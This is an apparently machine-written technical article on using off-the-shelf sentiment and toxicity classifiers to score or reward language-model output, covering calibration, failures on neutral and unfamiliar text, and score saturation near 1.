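# Off-the-shelf text classifiers as evaluators and reward signals for generated text

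## Ready-made classifiers and the two jobs they are given

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative, toxic or harmless. Developers have published thousands of them, and most were trained on text written by people, such as film reviews, tweets and comments on newspaper articles. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied them to text written by language models. An off-the-shelf classifier is one that a researcher downloads, or calls over the internet, and uses without retraining it on the new text. Some researchers average its scores to evaluate a system, reporting, for example, that 94% of the outputs are positive. Others use the scores to train a language model to produce higher-scoring text.

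### From a sentence to a label

Building a classifier starts with labelled texts. For sentiment, the labels often come from star ratings. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2018) labelled Yelp and Amazon reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative in *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation*, so three-star reviews fell in neither class. The developer also needs an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Most developers now start with one that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. A small final layer converts the encoder's numbers into one logit per class. A logit is an unbounded number that is higher when the text's features point more strongly to that class. Training adjusts the network until the correct class usually gets the highest logit.

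To classify the sentence "The plot drags, but the two leads are wonderful," the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), the encoder processes them, and the final layer outputs a logit for each class, say −1.2 for negative and 1.9 for positive. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Here e^1.9 is about 6.69 and e^−1.2 is about 0.30, so the positive class gets 6.69/6.99, or 0.957, and the negative class gets the remaining 0.043.

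With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Here the gap is 3.1, which equals the log-odds, ln(0.957/0.043). Applying the sigmoid function to it, 1/(1 + e^−3.1), gives the same 0.957. (When several labels can apply at once, as when a comment is both an insult and a threat, developers also use a sigmoid for each label separately.) The resulting probability is the confidence score, and a threshold turns it into a label. The sentence counts as positive at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.97.

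A two-class sentiment model has no output for "neither", because its two probabilities must add up to 1. A neutral sentence such as "I ate a cheese sandwich" still gets a score, and Xu and colleagues found the results noisy on sentences like this.

### Four classifiers and their stated uses

Developers usually state a classifier's purpose in its model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed these one- to two-page records and used a public toxicity detector as one of its two worked examples. Many model cards are now on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The cards vary widely in how much they contain.

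Marketing researchers built SiEBERT (siebert/sentiment-roberta-large-english) by further training RoBERTa-large, a large pre-trained encoder, on 15 English datasets of reviews, tweets and other texts, with positive and negative as the only labels. Jochen Hartmann (2021), in *New Release*, offered it to people who study social media. The model card for Hugging Face's *SiEBERT* reports an average accuracy of 93.2% on held-out texts from the same 15 datasets. When the developers left one dataset out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points on average. They still suggest that users label some of their own data by hand to check how well the model works on it.

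The card for *distilbert-imdb*, published on Hugging Face by the account lvwerra, has much less information. The developer fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's encoder BERT, for one pass over IMDb film reviews (1,563 batches of 16, or about 25,000 reviews). Accuracy on the evaluation set was 92.8%. The "Intended uses & limitations" section contains only the words "More information needed".

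A third model is the same DistilBERT encoder fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It scores 91.3% on SST-2's development set, but averages 78.1% on the SiEBERT group's 15 test sets and scores only 65.5% on review titles. Hugging Face's model card, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, warns that for the sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country, the positive probability is 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. Changing the country therefore moves the log-odds from about 2.1 to about −2.4. Microsoft Foundry's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* suggests using the model for "topic classification", although it classifies sentiment, and recommends it mostly as a starting point for further training. A hosted version, Hugging Face's *distilbert-distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, lets the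 caller apply softmax, sigmoid or neither, which returns the raw logits.

Perspective API is a hosted service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the service covers 18 languages and returns scores for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. It intended the scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators and let readers filter comments. On an early page, Conversation AI, the research effort behind the service, advised against fully automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

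The service is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day. Jigsaw planned to stop taking new access requests after February, and it will not provide direct help with migration.

Grading or training a language model is not among the stated uses of these four classifiers. Using them this way isn't necessarily wrong, but the accuracy figures on their cards come from other kinds of text, so whoever does so must show that the classifier works on generated text.

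### Scores as measurements

As an evaluator, the classifier scores a sample of a system's outputs. The researcher then condenses the scores into one number, commonly by averaging them or by reporting the share of outputs that score above a threshold. These methods can give different results. If every output scores 0.55, the average is 0.55, but with a threshold of 0.5 the system is "100% positive". To interpret a claim such as "94% positive", readers need to know which method produced it.

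The practice is widespread. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, David Hartmann (not Jochen Hartmann, one of SiEBERT's developers), Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to measure how people talk online in another 50. The trade publication OODA Loop describes spikes in requests to Perspective around 2021, as developers including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google checked how toxic their models' output was.

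### Scores as rewards

In the second job, the score decides which outputs training will reinforce. Xu and colleagues used a classifier's score this way to train a system to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa, without paired examples. One network deleted the emotional words from a sentence and another added words of the required sentiment. The reward trained the deleting network and combined the classifier's confidence that the result had the target sentiment with BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences the result shares with the original.

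The combination was a weighted harmonic mean:

R = (1 + β²) · BLEU · confidence / (β² · BLEU + confidence), with β = 0.5.

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. An output with confidence 0.95 and BLEU 0.01 scores about 0.012, and one with confidence 0.80 and BLEU 0.22 scores about 0.26, whereas a plain average would give them nearly equal scores (0.48 and 0.51). Including BLEU mattered because a sentiment score doesn't measure whether the output keeps the topic. An earlier system in the comparison turned "Worst cleaning job ever!" into "Great food and great service!" On Yelp, that system hit the target sentiment 93% of the time with a BLEU score of 1.17 out of 100, while Xu and colleagues' system reached 80% and 22.46. Xu and colleagues had trained the reward classifier themselves on the same reviews, so it was not strictly off the shelf. They used a different classifier for the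 evaluation.

Other researchers use a classifier in place of human judges. In *Natural Language Generation Using Reinforcement Learning with External Rewards*, Srinivasan, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) considered it impractical to collect human judgements during training, so they trained a simple classifier on the "useful" scores of Yelp reviews. They used its output as one of four equally weighted rewards.

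There are three main ways to act on such a reward.

**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** The language model in training, known as the policy, writes a text; the classifier scores it; and an update makes high-scoring texts more probable. Left alone, this can pull the policy far from normal language, so researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the same model before training. In a common form the policy maximises

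r(x, y) − β · ln[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)],

where r is the score of text y for prompt x, p is its probability under the policy, p₀ is its probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence. Suppose β is 0.1 and a text with a score of 0.95 has become 20 times as probable as before. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.30, which leaves 0.65. A text that scores 0.80 and is no more probable than before keeps its full 0.80.

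In **best-of-n selection**, the model writes n texts for the same prompt, and the researcher keeps the one the classifier scores highest. This leaves the model unchanged but requires n times as much generation. The result depends on how well the classifier ranks texts that may be very similar.

To train a model on preference pairs, the researcher scores two texts for the same prompt with the classifier and marks the higher-scoring one as better. Training then raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one, usually while keeping the model close to a reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage, and an early DPO experiment on sentiment built its pairs from classifier scores. The pairs don't record the size of the score difference, so texts scored 0.97 and 0.96 are treated the same as texts scored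 0.97 and 0.03.

An experiment can use the same classifier as both reward and evaluator. In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using the SST-2 DistilBERT model as the reward for sentiment and Perspective as the reward for low toxicity. They sorted the outputs into five equal groups by score, trained the model with a KL penalty to associate each group with a special marker, and then generated text with the top group's marker. They also used the same two classifiers for the automatic evaluation. On neutral prompts, the share of continuations that the sentiment classifier labelled positive rose from 50% to 95%. Human raters, who compared outputs in pairs, found the trained model's text more positive in 58% of comparisons and the original model's in 4%.

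### What has to hold between a score and a claim

A classifier is reliable if it gives the same text the same score every time. A downloaded model whose files do not change is close to perfectly reliable. An online service may be less reliable, because its owner can replace the model behind it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a changelog. Hartmann and colleagues recount that other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have released stored scores for 5.9 million texts.

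Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim made from it, and reliability does not guarantee it. A program that returned 0.94 for every text would be perfectly reliable and measure nothing. For a classifier score to carry a claim about generated text, several links have to hold, and they can fail separately:

- the classifier measures the right concept;
- it is accurate on this kind of text;
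- a higher score means more of the quality in question;
- its errors fall equally on the systems under comparison;
- all this survives when a model trains to raise the score.

A convenient score is easily used to measure concepts it was not designed for. Researchers have used Perspective's toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models, none of which is toxicity as Jigsaw defined it. On tweets by members of Congress, the scores matched human judgements of incivility poorly at every threshold. The best F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.33. Jigsaw's instructions to annotators also differed from its own definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the instructions accepted either condition.

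A classifier can misjudge a text for mundane reasons. Perspective, for example, scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation omitted. This hardly matters for a short comment, but it meant that most of a page of generated prose had no influence on the score.

Ranking texts by score also assumes that the order of the scores is meaningful. A classifier trained on two labels learns to tell the classes apart, but gets no direct training on degrees within a class. Many good outputs may also score close to 1, an effect known as saturation. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes the Perspective score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a half-toxic, half-harmless sample. In their view, a score corresponds neither to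 severity nor to agreement among annotators. If they are right, a comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.8.

Unequal error rates can make two equally good systems look different. Suppose readers would find 80% of each system's outputs positive, and the classifier never mistakes a negative text for a positive one but misses 5% of the first system's positive texts and 15% of the second's. The measured shares are then 76% and 68%, and the first system appears to lead by eight points. Even a small difference in subject matter could cause this, since the name of a country can change the SST-2 model's output. A difference in language can too. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

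Training a model on a classifier's score can make that score less reliable. When the classifier is used only as an evaluator, it scores text the model would have written anyway, so a researcher can compare a sample of its scores with human readers' judgements and learn roughly how far to trust the average. When it is used as a reward, training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, including texts the classifier overrates, so a check made before training may no longer apply to what the model writes afterwards.

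## How a classifier scores text unlike its training data

Language models write a lot of text that looks nothing like a review, such as opening fragments, stories, sentences that stop halfway, and passages with no opinion in them. A two-class sentiment model has no output for "neither", so it labels all of this text positive or negative, often with high confidence.

### A label for every input

The model card for SST-2 DistilBERT includes the example "This film was filmed in Afghanistan", which a reader would call neutral. The model can represent that only by producing two equal logits, which softmax would turn into probabilities of 0.5 each.

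Training pushes the two logits apart. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so widening the gap in favour of the correct class always lowers it. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) attributes much of the overconfidence in classifiers to this pressure towards ever larger logits. Every training example has one of two labels, so a gap of zero is never the best answer.

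When a sentence expresses no sentiment, incidental words such as a country's name determine its score. Hugging Face reports a positive probability of 0.08 for the sentence about Afghanistan, which means 92% confidence that it is negative. If a system wrote this neutral sentence once about Afghanistan and once about France, which scores 0.89, its average score would be 0.485 and half of its output would count as positive.

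Readers of Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) tried the same model on suggestions for a meal. It scored barbecue 0.984 negative, Indian food 0.863 positive, and "Let's go eat babies" 0.972 positive. Locusts scored 0.933 negative, but curried locusts scored 0.694 positive. People picked these examples for being funny, so the examples can't show how common such errors are.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a more systematic test in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the CheckList testing method. They fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on SST-2 and counted any positive probability between 1/3 and 2/3 (log-odds between −0.69 and 0.69) as neutral. Even with this wide band, BERT failed on 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed on 81.8%. Both were nearly perfect on short sentences with a clear opinion. Three commercial services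 from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which are not limited to two labels, failed on between 0% and 7.6% of the same neutral sentences. Training on only two labels therefore probably caused the encoders' failures, and adding a neutral band afterwards doesn't fix them.

More labels don't prevent every error. When the neutral sentence contained a negation ("This aircraft is not private"), the commercial services failed on 40% to 74% of cases and the two SST-2 models on more than 95%. A plausible reason is that "not" appears in many complaints, so it works as a negative cue even in neutral sentences.

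### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks, confidence eventually rises towards 1 as inputs become less familiar, when it would be more helpful for it to fall. These networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

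The proof follows one input as it moves outwards:

1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The point αx travels away from the origin in a straight line, crossing from region to region.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many of them, so the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. Inside that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have identical weights there, one logit grows fastest for almost every direction, and its lead over the others increases without limit.
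4. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, if the gap between two classes in the last region is 0.3α + 0.5, the confidence is 0.69 at α = 1, 0.97 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 30. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows this rise but doesn't prevent it. Hein and colleagues also tested this on image classifiers by brightening random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28.1 for one of house numbers.

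This theorem does not directly apply to the transformers behind SiEBERT and DistilBERT, although people sometimes cite it as if it covered every neural network.

One reason the theorem from Hein and colleagues does not directly apply to text classifiers is that it needs unbounded inputs. A sentence cannot be scaled up like a vector of numbers. The tokeniser picks entries from a fixed vocabulary and the encoder accepts a limited number of them, so the possible inputs are finite and none is infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover images either, because pixel values have a maximum.

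The other is layer normalisation, which transformers repeat throughout the network. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Before the scale and offset, a list of 768 numbers, as in DistilBERT, has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7, however large the original numbers were. Later layers multiply these bounded numbers by fixed weights, so the logits are bounded too. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, concludes that layer normalisation bounds the logits on any input, while batch normalisation is guaranteed to do so only on the training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that the logits are bounded for transformers that normalise their final representation, whatever the earlier layers do.

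Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, showed that a single normalisation layer anywhere in a network is enough to bound its expected output. Their proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a regression task. In small experiments with two layers of 128 units, networks without normalisation continued the local trend outside the training range, while normalised ones levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training finds the weights, since the paper also shows that other weights that fit the training data equally well can produce arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalisation.

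Normalisation rules out the unbounded growth in the theorem, but a classifier with bounded logits can still be nearly certain. Suppose the weights that turn the normalised list into the gap between two logits form a vector of length 0.5. The gap could then reach about 13.9, which gives a confidence of 0.999999. The barbecue suggestion's score required a gap of only 4.1. The theorem is also a poor model of the practical problem, since most machine-written text is ordinary English and lies fairly close to the training data.

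### Accuracy and calibration after a shift

To find out whether confidence can be trusted on less familiar text, researchers compare it with accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

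ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is its average confidence. Confidence here refers to the predicted label, so a positive probability of 0.08 counts as 0.92 for "negative".

Suppose 60 of 100 texts fall in the top confidence bin, with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 fall in a lower bin, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.062. ECE doesn't show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. A low ECE also doesn't imply high accuracy, because a classifier that guessed at random with a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE near zero on a balanced two-class test.

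LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured both quantities for a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses ranked by people to score a response to a prompt. The task was to pick the better of two summaries. They treated the two summaries as classes and applied softmax to their scores. To create a shift, they translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

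| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model lost almost a third of its advantage over chance with translated responses. Its confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. Translating only the prompts did little damage and improved calibration.

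In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues corrupted the text by inserting, deleting or replacing random words with increasing probability. Accuracy fell steadily. With light corruption of the responses, confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, so the model was overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell sharply, and the model became better calibrated than on the original text. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the heavily corrupted responses were gibberish, so it is doubtful that one was still better than the other. Results on the translated responses resembled those on text with about 15% corruption.

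This pattern comes from one reward model on one summarisation dataset, so it may not hold for sentiment classifiers. If it does, their confidence will be most misleading on slightly unfamiliar text, such as a fluent machine-written paragraph. The evidence on accuracy comes directly from sentiment models. The SST-2 DistilBERT model's accuracy fell by an average of 13 points on 15 other test sets, a larger drop than any in the table, even though people wrote all of those texts.

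### Behavioural tests of sentiment models

An average over a test set does not show which sentences a classifier gets wrong. CheckList adapts a method from software engineering and uses many short test cases, each aimed at a single ability. Some have a known correct label. Others change a text in a way that should not affect the label, such as swapping one city for another, or in a way that should move the score in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

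Ribeiro and colleagues' two SST-2 models had accuracies of 92.7% (BERT) and 94.8% (RoBERTa) on SST-2 itself. Their failure rates on some of the tests were:

| Test | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion | "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Changed opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Author against others | "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 38.8% | 30.0% |
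| Question answered "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Praise negated from a distance | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Fear denied at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |

Both models recognise words such as "extraordinary" and "awful", but they handle the grammar around them unevenly. The two models were trained on the same sentences, so the last row also shows how much the score depends on the encoder.

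In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used machine-written text to look for weaknesses in two classifiers, SiEBERT and the SST-2 DistilBERT model. They gave Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, the first five words of sentences from IMDb reviews and had it write 100,000 new sentences. Llama also classified the sentences, and the researchers ranked them by the difference between its probability and the classifier's. Annotators looked for patterns in the 10,000 largest disagreements and turned those patterns into templates with known labels.

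SiEBERT's accuracy is 92.4% on SST-2's validation set, but it was 10.2% on sentences of the form "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong". DistilBERT's accuracy on those sentences was 2.8%. Both did better when the sentences went from praise to blame (57.3% and 44.8%), perhaps because film critics more often write in that order. When "I was wrong" came first instead, SiEBERT's accuracy fell to 10.9% and DistilBERT's to 6.0%. DistilBERT misclassified "I was blown away by this book" every time, while SiEBERT classified it correctly 98.8% of the time. Neither model ever classified "a perfect little atrocity" as negative.

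Zhao and colleagues deliberately tested the sentences where failure was most likely, and a typical output may contain none of these constructions, so these percentages are not error rates for generated text. The tests are useful for recognising which outputs to distrust. For example, 10% accuracy on "I was wrong" is relevant to a model that writes stories in which characters change their minds, but probably not to one that writes short product blurbs.

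### What is different about generated text

Researchers often test language models on the opening words of a sentence and score the prompt, the continuation or both. With so few words, a name or a topic strongly affects the score, as the country example shows. CheckList's tweets to airlines contain other cues, and swapping one location for another changed BERT's prediction in only 7.6% of cases and RoBERTa's in 6.4%. Classifiers can also struggle with short texts written by people, as the SST-2 DistilBERT model did with review titles.

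Generators usually stop at a fixed number of tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word. A partial word is a small problem if typing errors are a fair comparison, since swapping two neighbouring letters changed about 5% of BERT's predictions and 4% of RoBERTa's. Losing the end of a text can matter more because the end may contain the overall judgment. "I thought this book was nice" is positive on its own, but the next sentence could reverse it. The classifier may therefore label the truncated text correctly and still misjudge the text the model was generating. Perspective's 501-character limit causes the same problem by cutting off the end of longer texts, even complete ones.

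A generator stuck in a loop can repeat the same cheerful phrase ten times, which gives a sentiment classifier ten positive cues even though a reader would see a malfunction. The evidence on how this affects scores is indirect. When Ribeiro and colleagues added one positive phrase to a tweet, the positive score dropped by more than 0.1 in 0.2% of cases for BERT and 10.2% for RoBERTa. Extra praise therefore rarely lowers the score by much, but the test added only one phrase, which is very different from a loop.

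A balanced answer or a news summary contains opinions that its author does not hold. Classifiers respond to the opinion words and often miss who holds the opinion, which is why the SST-2 models misclassified roughly a third of the "some people hate you" sentences.

In fiction, dark words may describe the weather or the villain, and the story may still end happily. Machine-written fiction seems to contain more of this atmospheric description than human fiction does. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) classified sentences by how they present the setting. Among the first 15 sentences of English stories by OpenAI's GPT 4.1, about 47% conveyed mood through light, sound, smell or weather, compared with about 19% in novels and stories by human authors. One continuation opens under a "sullen, unpolished grey" sky. The word "sullen" may well lower the story's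 score from a sentiment model, but the study did not measure sentiment, so the size of that effect is unknown.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, report that sentiment varies less in machine-written text than in human writing. When they rewrote texts in a neutral tone, the sentiment profile of the machine-written ones also changed less than that of the human-written ones. They used this difference to detect machine authorship in news, essays, academic papers, comments and code. They measured sentiment by prompting a language model, so an off-the-shelf classifier might not show the same pattern. If it does, a small bias in the classifier could greatly change the percentage of outputs reported as positive. For example, if all outputs score between 0.52 and 0.58 and the threshold is 0.5, 100% count as positive, but if the classifier scored everything 0.1 lower, 0% would.

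### A classifier that held up

Rohrbacher and colleagues also provide the best evidence here that a classifier trained on human writing can work on machine-written text. Their classifiers assign each sentence of a story to one of five categories: space a character moves through, space that conveys a mood, space a character looks at, neutral description of a place, or no space. They used an existing classifier for German and trained a RoBERTa model for English. Both were trained only on fiction by human authors.

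To check the classifiers, two annotators labelled 600 sentences generated by GPT 4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Mistral 3.2, with 75 sentences for each combination of model and language. The annotators agreed on 79.2% of the sentences and settled the rest by discussion. The classifiers matched the final labels 78.0% of the time.

| Generator | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 81.3% | 85.3% |
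| Gemma 3 | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 3.2 | 72.0% | 62.7% |

With 75 sentences per cell, each figure has a margin of error of roughly eight to eleven percentage points, so most of the differences could be chance, but Mistral's result in German is too low for chance to explain. The annotators noticed that Mistral sometimes wrote ungrammatical or incoherent sentences that seemed to describe a space but made no sense. They labelled these "no space", while the classifier tended to assign them to one of the spatial categories.

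This is another forced choice, even though the classifier had a "no space" category for sentences that fit none of the others. The training examples for that category were well-formed sentences about other things, which the broken sentences did not resemble. Across all generators, the classifiers correctly labeled only 58.6% of the sentences that belonged in "no space". The errors were also uneven across generators. More than half of the "no space" sentences mislabeled as mood came from Mistral, which makes its stories look more atmospheric than they are.

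The study's main finding, about the balance between mood and movement, holds despite the classifiers' errors, because they confused those two categories in only 4 of 300 English sentences and 2 of 300 German ones. A classifier with 78% accuracy can be good enough for a comparison if it rarely confuses the categories being compared. Rohrbacher and colleagues could show this only because they had labelled a sample.

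The fiction classifiers transferred but the sentiment models failed on many test sentences, partly because the tests differed. Rohrbacher and colleagues drew sentences across all the generators and languages, while Zhao and colleagues looked for errors. The tasks also differed. The fiction classifiers moved from human stories to machine stories, so the genre stayed the same. Their labels covered every sentence, including those with nothing to measure. The evidence for a label was usually explicit, such as a verb of movement or a mention of a smell, whereas in the sentiment tests "I was wrong" reversed the meaning of the sentence before it.

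Whether a machine wrote the text seems to matter less than whether the text is fluent and the genre familiar. When both were true, accuracy stayed close to the annotators' agreement with each other, and it dropped where the text broke down. Training on more varied data probably helps too. SiEBERT, which was trained on 15 varied datasets, lost far less accuracy on unfamiliar data than the SST-2 DistilBERT model did. All four generators in the fiction study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may write fewer broken sentences, but they may also write in ways that nobody has yet tested these classifiers on.

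### Detecting unfamiliar text

Discarding low-confidence predictions, the simplest way to screen out texts too unfamiliar to score, fails on the texts discussed here because the classifier's confidence on a sentence about barbecue is above any reasonable cut-off.

A better signal may be available in the logits. Softmax discards their overall level: logits of 3.8 and 6.9 give the same positive probability, 0.957, as the −1.2 and 1.9 of the earlier example. The energy score retains the level:

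E = −ln Σ e^(logit).

The energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. It is −1.94 for logits of −1.2 and 1.9, and −6.94 for logits of 3.8 and 6.9. A lower score suggests a familiar input, assuming that training raises a class's logit for texts that resemble its examples. The method needs no retraining, but it needs the raw logits, which some hosted services do not return.

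LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score to their reward model and used it to detect the translated texts. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that the method ranks a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. The method scored 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% for both. At a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was between 60% and 72%. A filter this weak would discard much of the good data or let through much of the bad. A change of language is also a much more obvious shift than a change from human to machine English.

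Other methods change the training, so the result is no longer an off-the-shelf classifier. Logit normalisation holds the overall size (norm) of the logit vector constant during training, so that the network can't lower its loss by making all the logits larger. In tests on images, this made familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to tell apart. Hein and colleagues instead trained image classifiers to spread their probability evenly when shown noise. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, this cut average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value, without reducing accuracy on real images. But average confidence barely changed on photographs from a similar collection with different categories. It was 0.764 with ordinary training, and 0.761 and 0.764 with the two versions of the noise training.

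Rashid adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the encoder's output values, so it overtakes the other logits when those values become very large. The network also trains on a separate set of unfamiliar examples. In a transformer, layer normalisation stops the values from growing without limit, so most of the benefit would have to come from those examples, and someone would have to choose ones that resemble the text to be scored.

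The ranking step in Zhao and colleagues' study is probably the easiest to reuse for text. A researcher scores the outputs with the classifier and a second, different model, then reads the outputs on which the two models disagree most. This needs no retraining or access to logits, and it finds likely errors rather than texts that are merely unusual, but it can't find errors that both models share. In the original study, the second model had also written the sentences, so its weaknesses could have affected both the texts and the check.

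## Why near-certain scores rank pairs of texts poorly

A classifier can label every output correctly and still rank pairs of outputs poorly. Best-of-n selection and preference pairs both depend on that ranking, usually among texts that the same model generated for the same prompt. If the model is good, those texts may all be positive and score above 0.99.

Comparing texts by near-certain scores has three problems. Rounding can give different texts the same score. Training on two labels doesn't teach the classifier which of two positive texts is more positive. And a probability measures how certain the label is, while the researcher usually wants to know how strongly the text expresses the sentiment. Switching from probabilities to log-odds fixes only the rounding problem.

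### How scores crowd near 1

The sigmoid function p = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns the log-odds z into a positive probability, has the slope

dp/dz = e^−z / (1 + e^−z)² = p(1 − p).

The slope of the sigmoid peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Raising the log-odds by 2 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if they start at 0, but only from 0.9975 to 0.9997 if they start at 6, a change almost 180 times smaller.

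Training pushes scores into the flat part of the curve, because wider gaps in favour of the correct class keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. Misclassified training examples normally limit this, because making every prediction more confident raises the loss on the wrong ones. There is no such limit when the training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. With those weights, doubling the final layer's weights and offsets doubles every gap in favour of the correct class, which lowers the loss on every example. Larger multiples lower it further, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

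The pressure to raise scores weakens as they rise but never reaches zero. For a positive example, the slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), which is about −e^−z when z is large. If gradient descent acted on z directly, z would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching 8 would take about seven times as many steps as reaching 6. In practice, developers stop after a few passes through the data or penalise large weights. Whether a typical positive review scores 0.98 or 0.9998 therefore depends partly on how long they trained the model.

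Researchers ran into saturation early when they used classifiers as rewards. *Diversity-Promoting GAN* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks, in which one network writes text and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from human writing. In earlier systems of this kind, such as SeqGAN, the reward was the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the text. Xu, Ren and colleagues wanted to reward novelty, and they gave the example of a mildly novel sentence receiving 0.997 and an extremely novel one receiving 0.998.

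SeqGAN's discriminator also gave most generated text a reward near 0, because it was 98.35% accurate on Yelp reviews and 99.63% accurate on Amazon reviews. It gave "Love it!" practically the same reward as the more informative "Both had the brisket and it was delicious".

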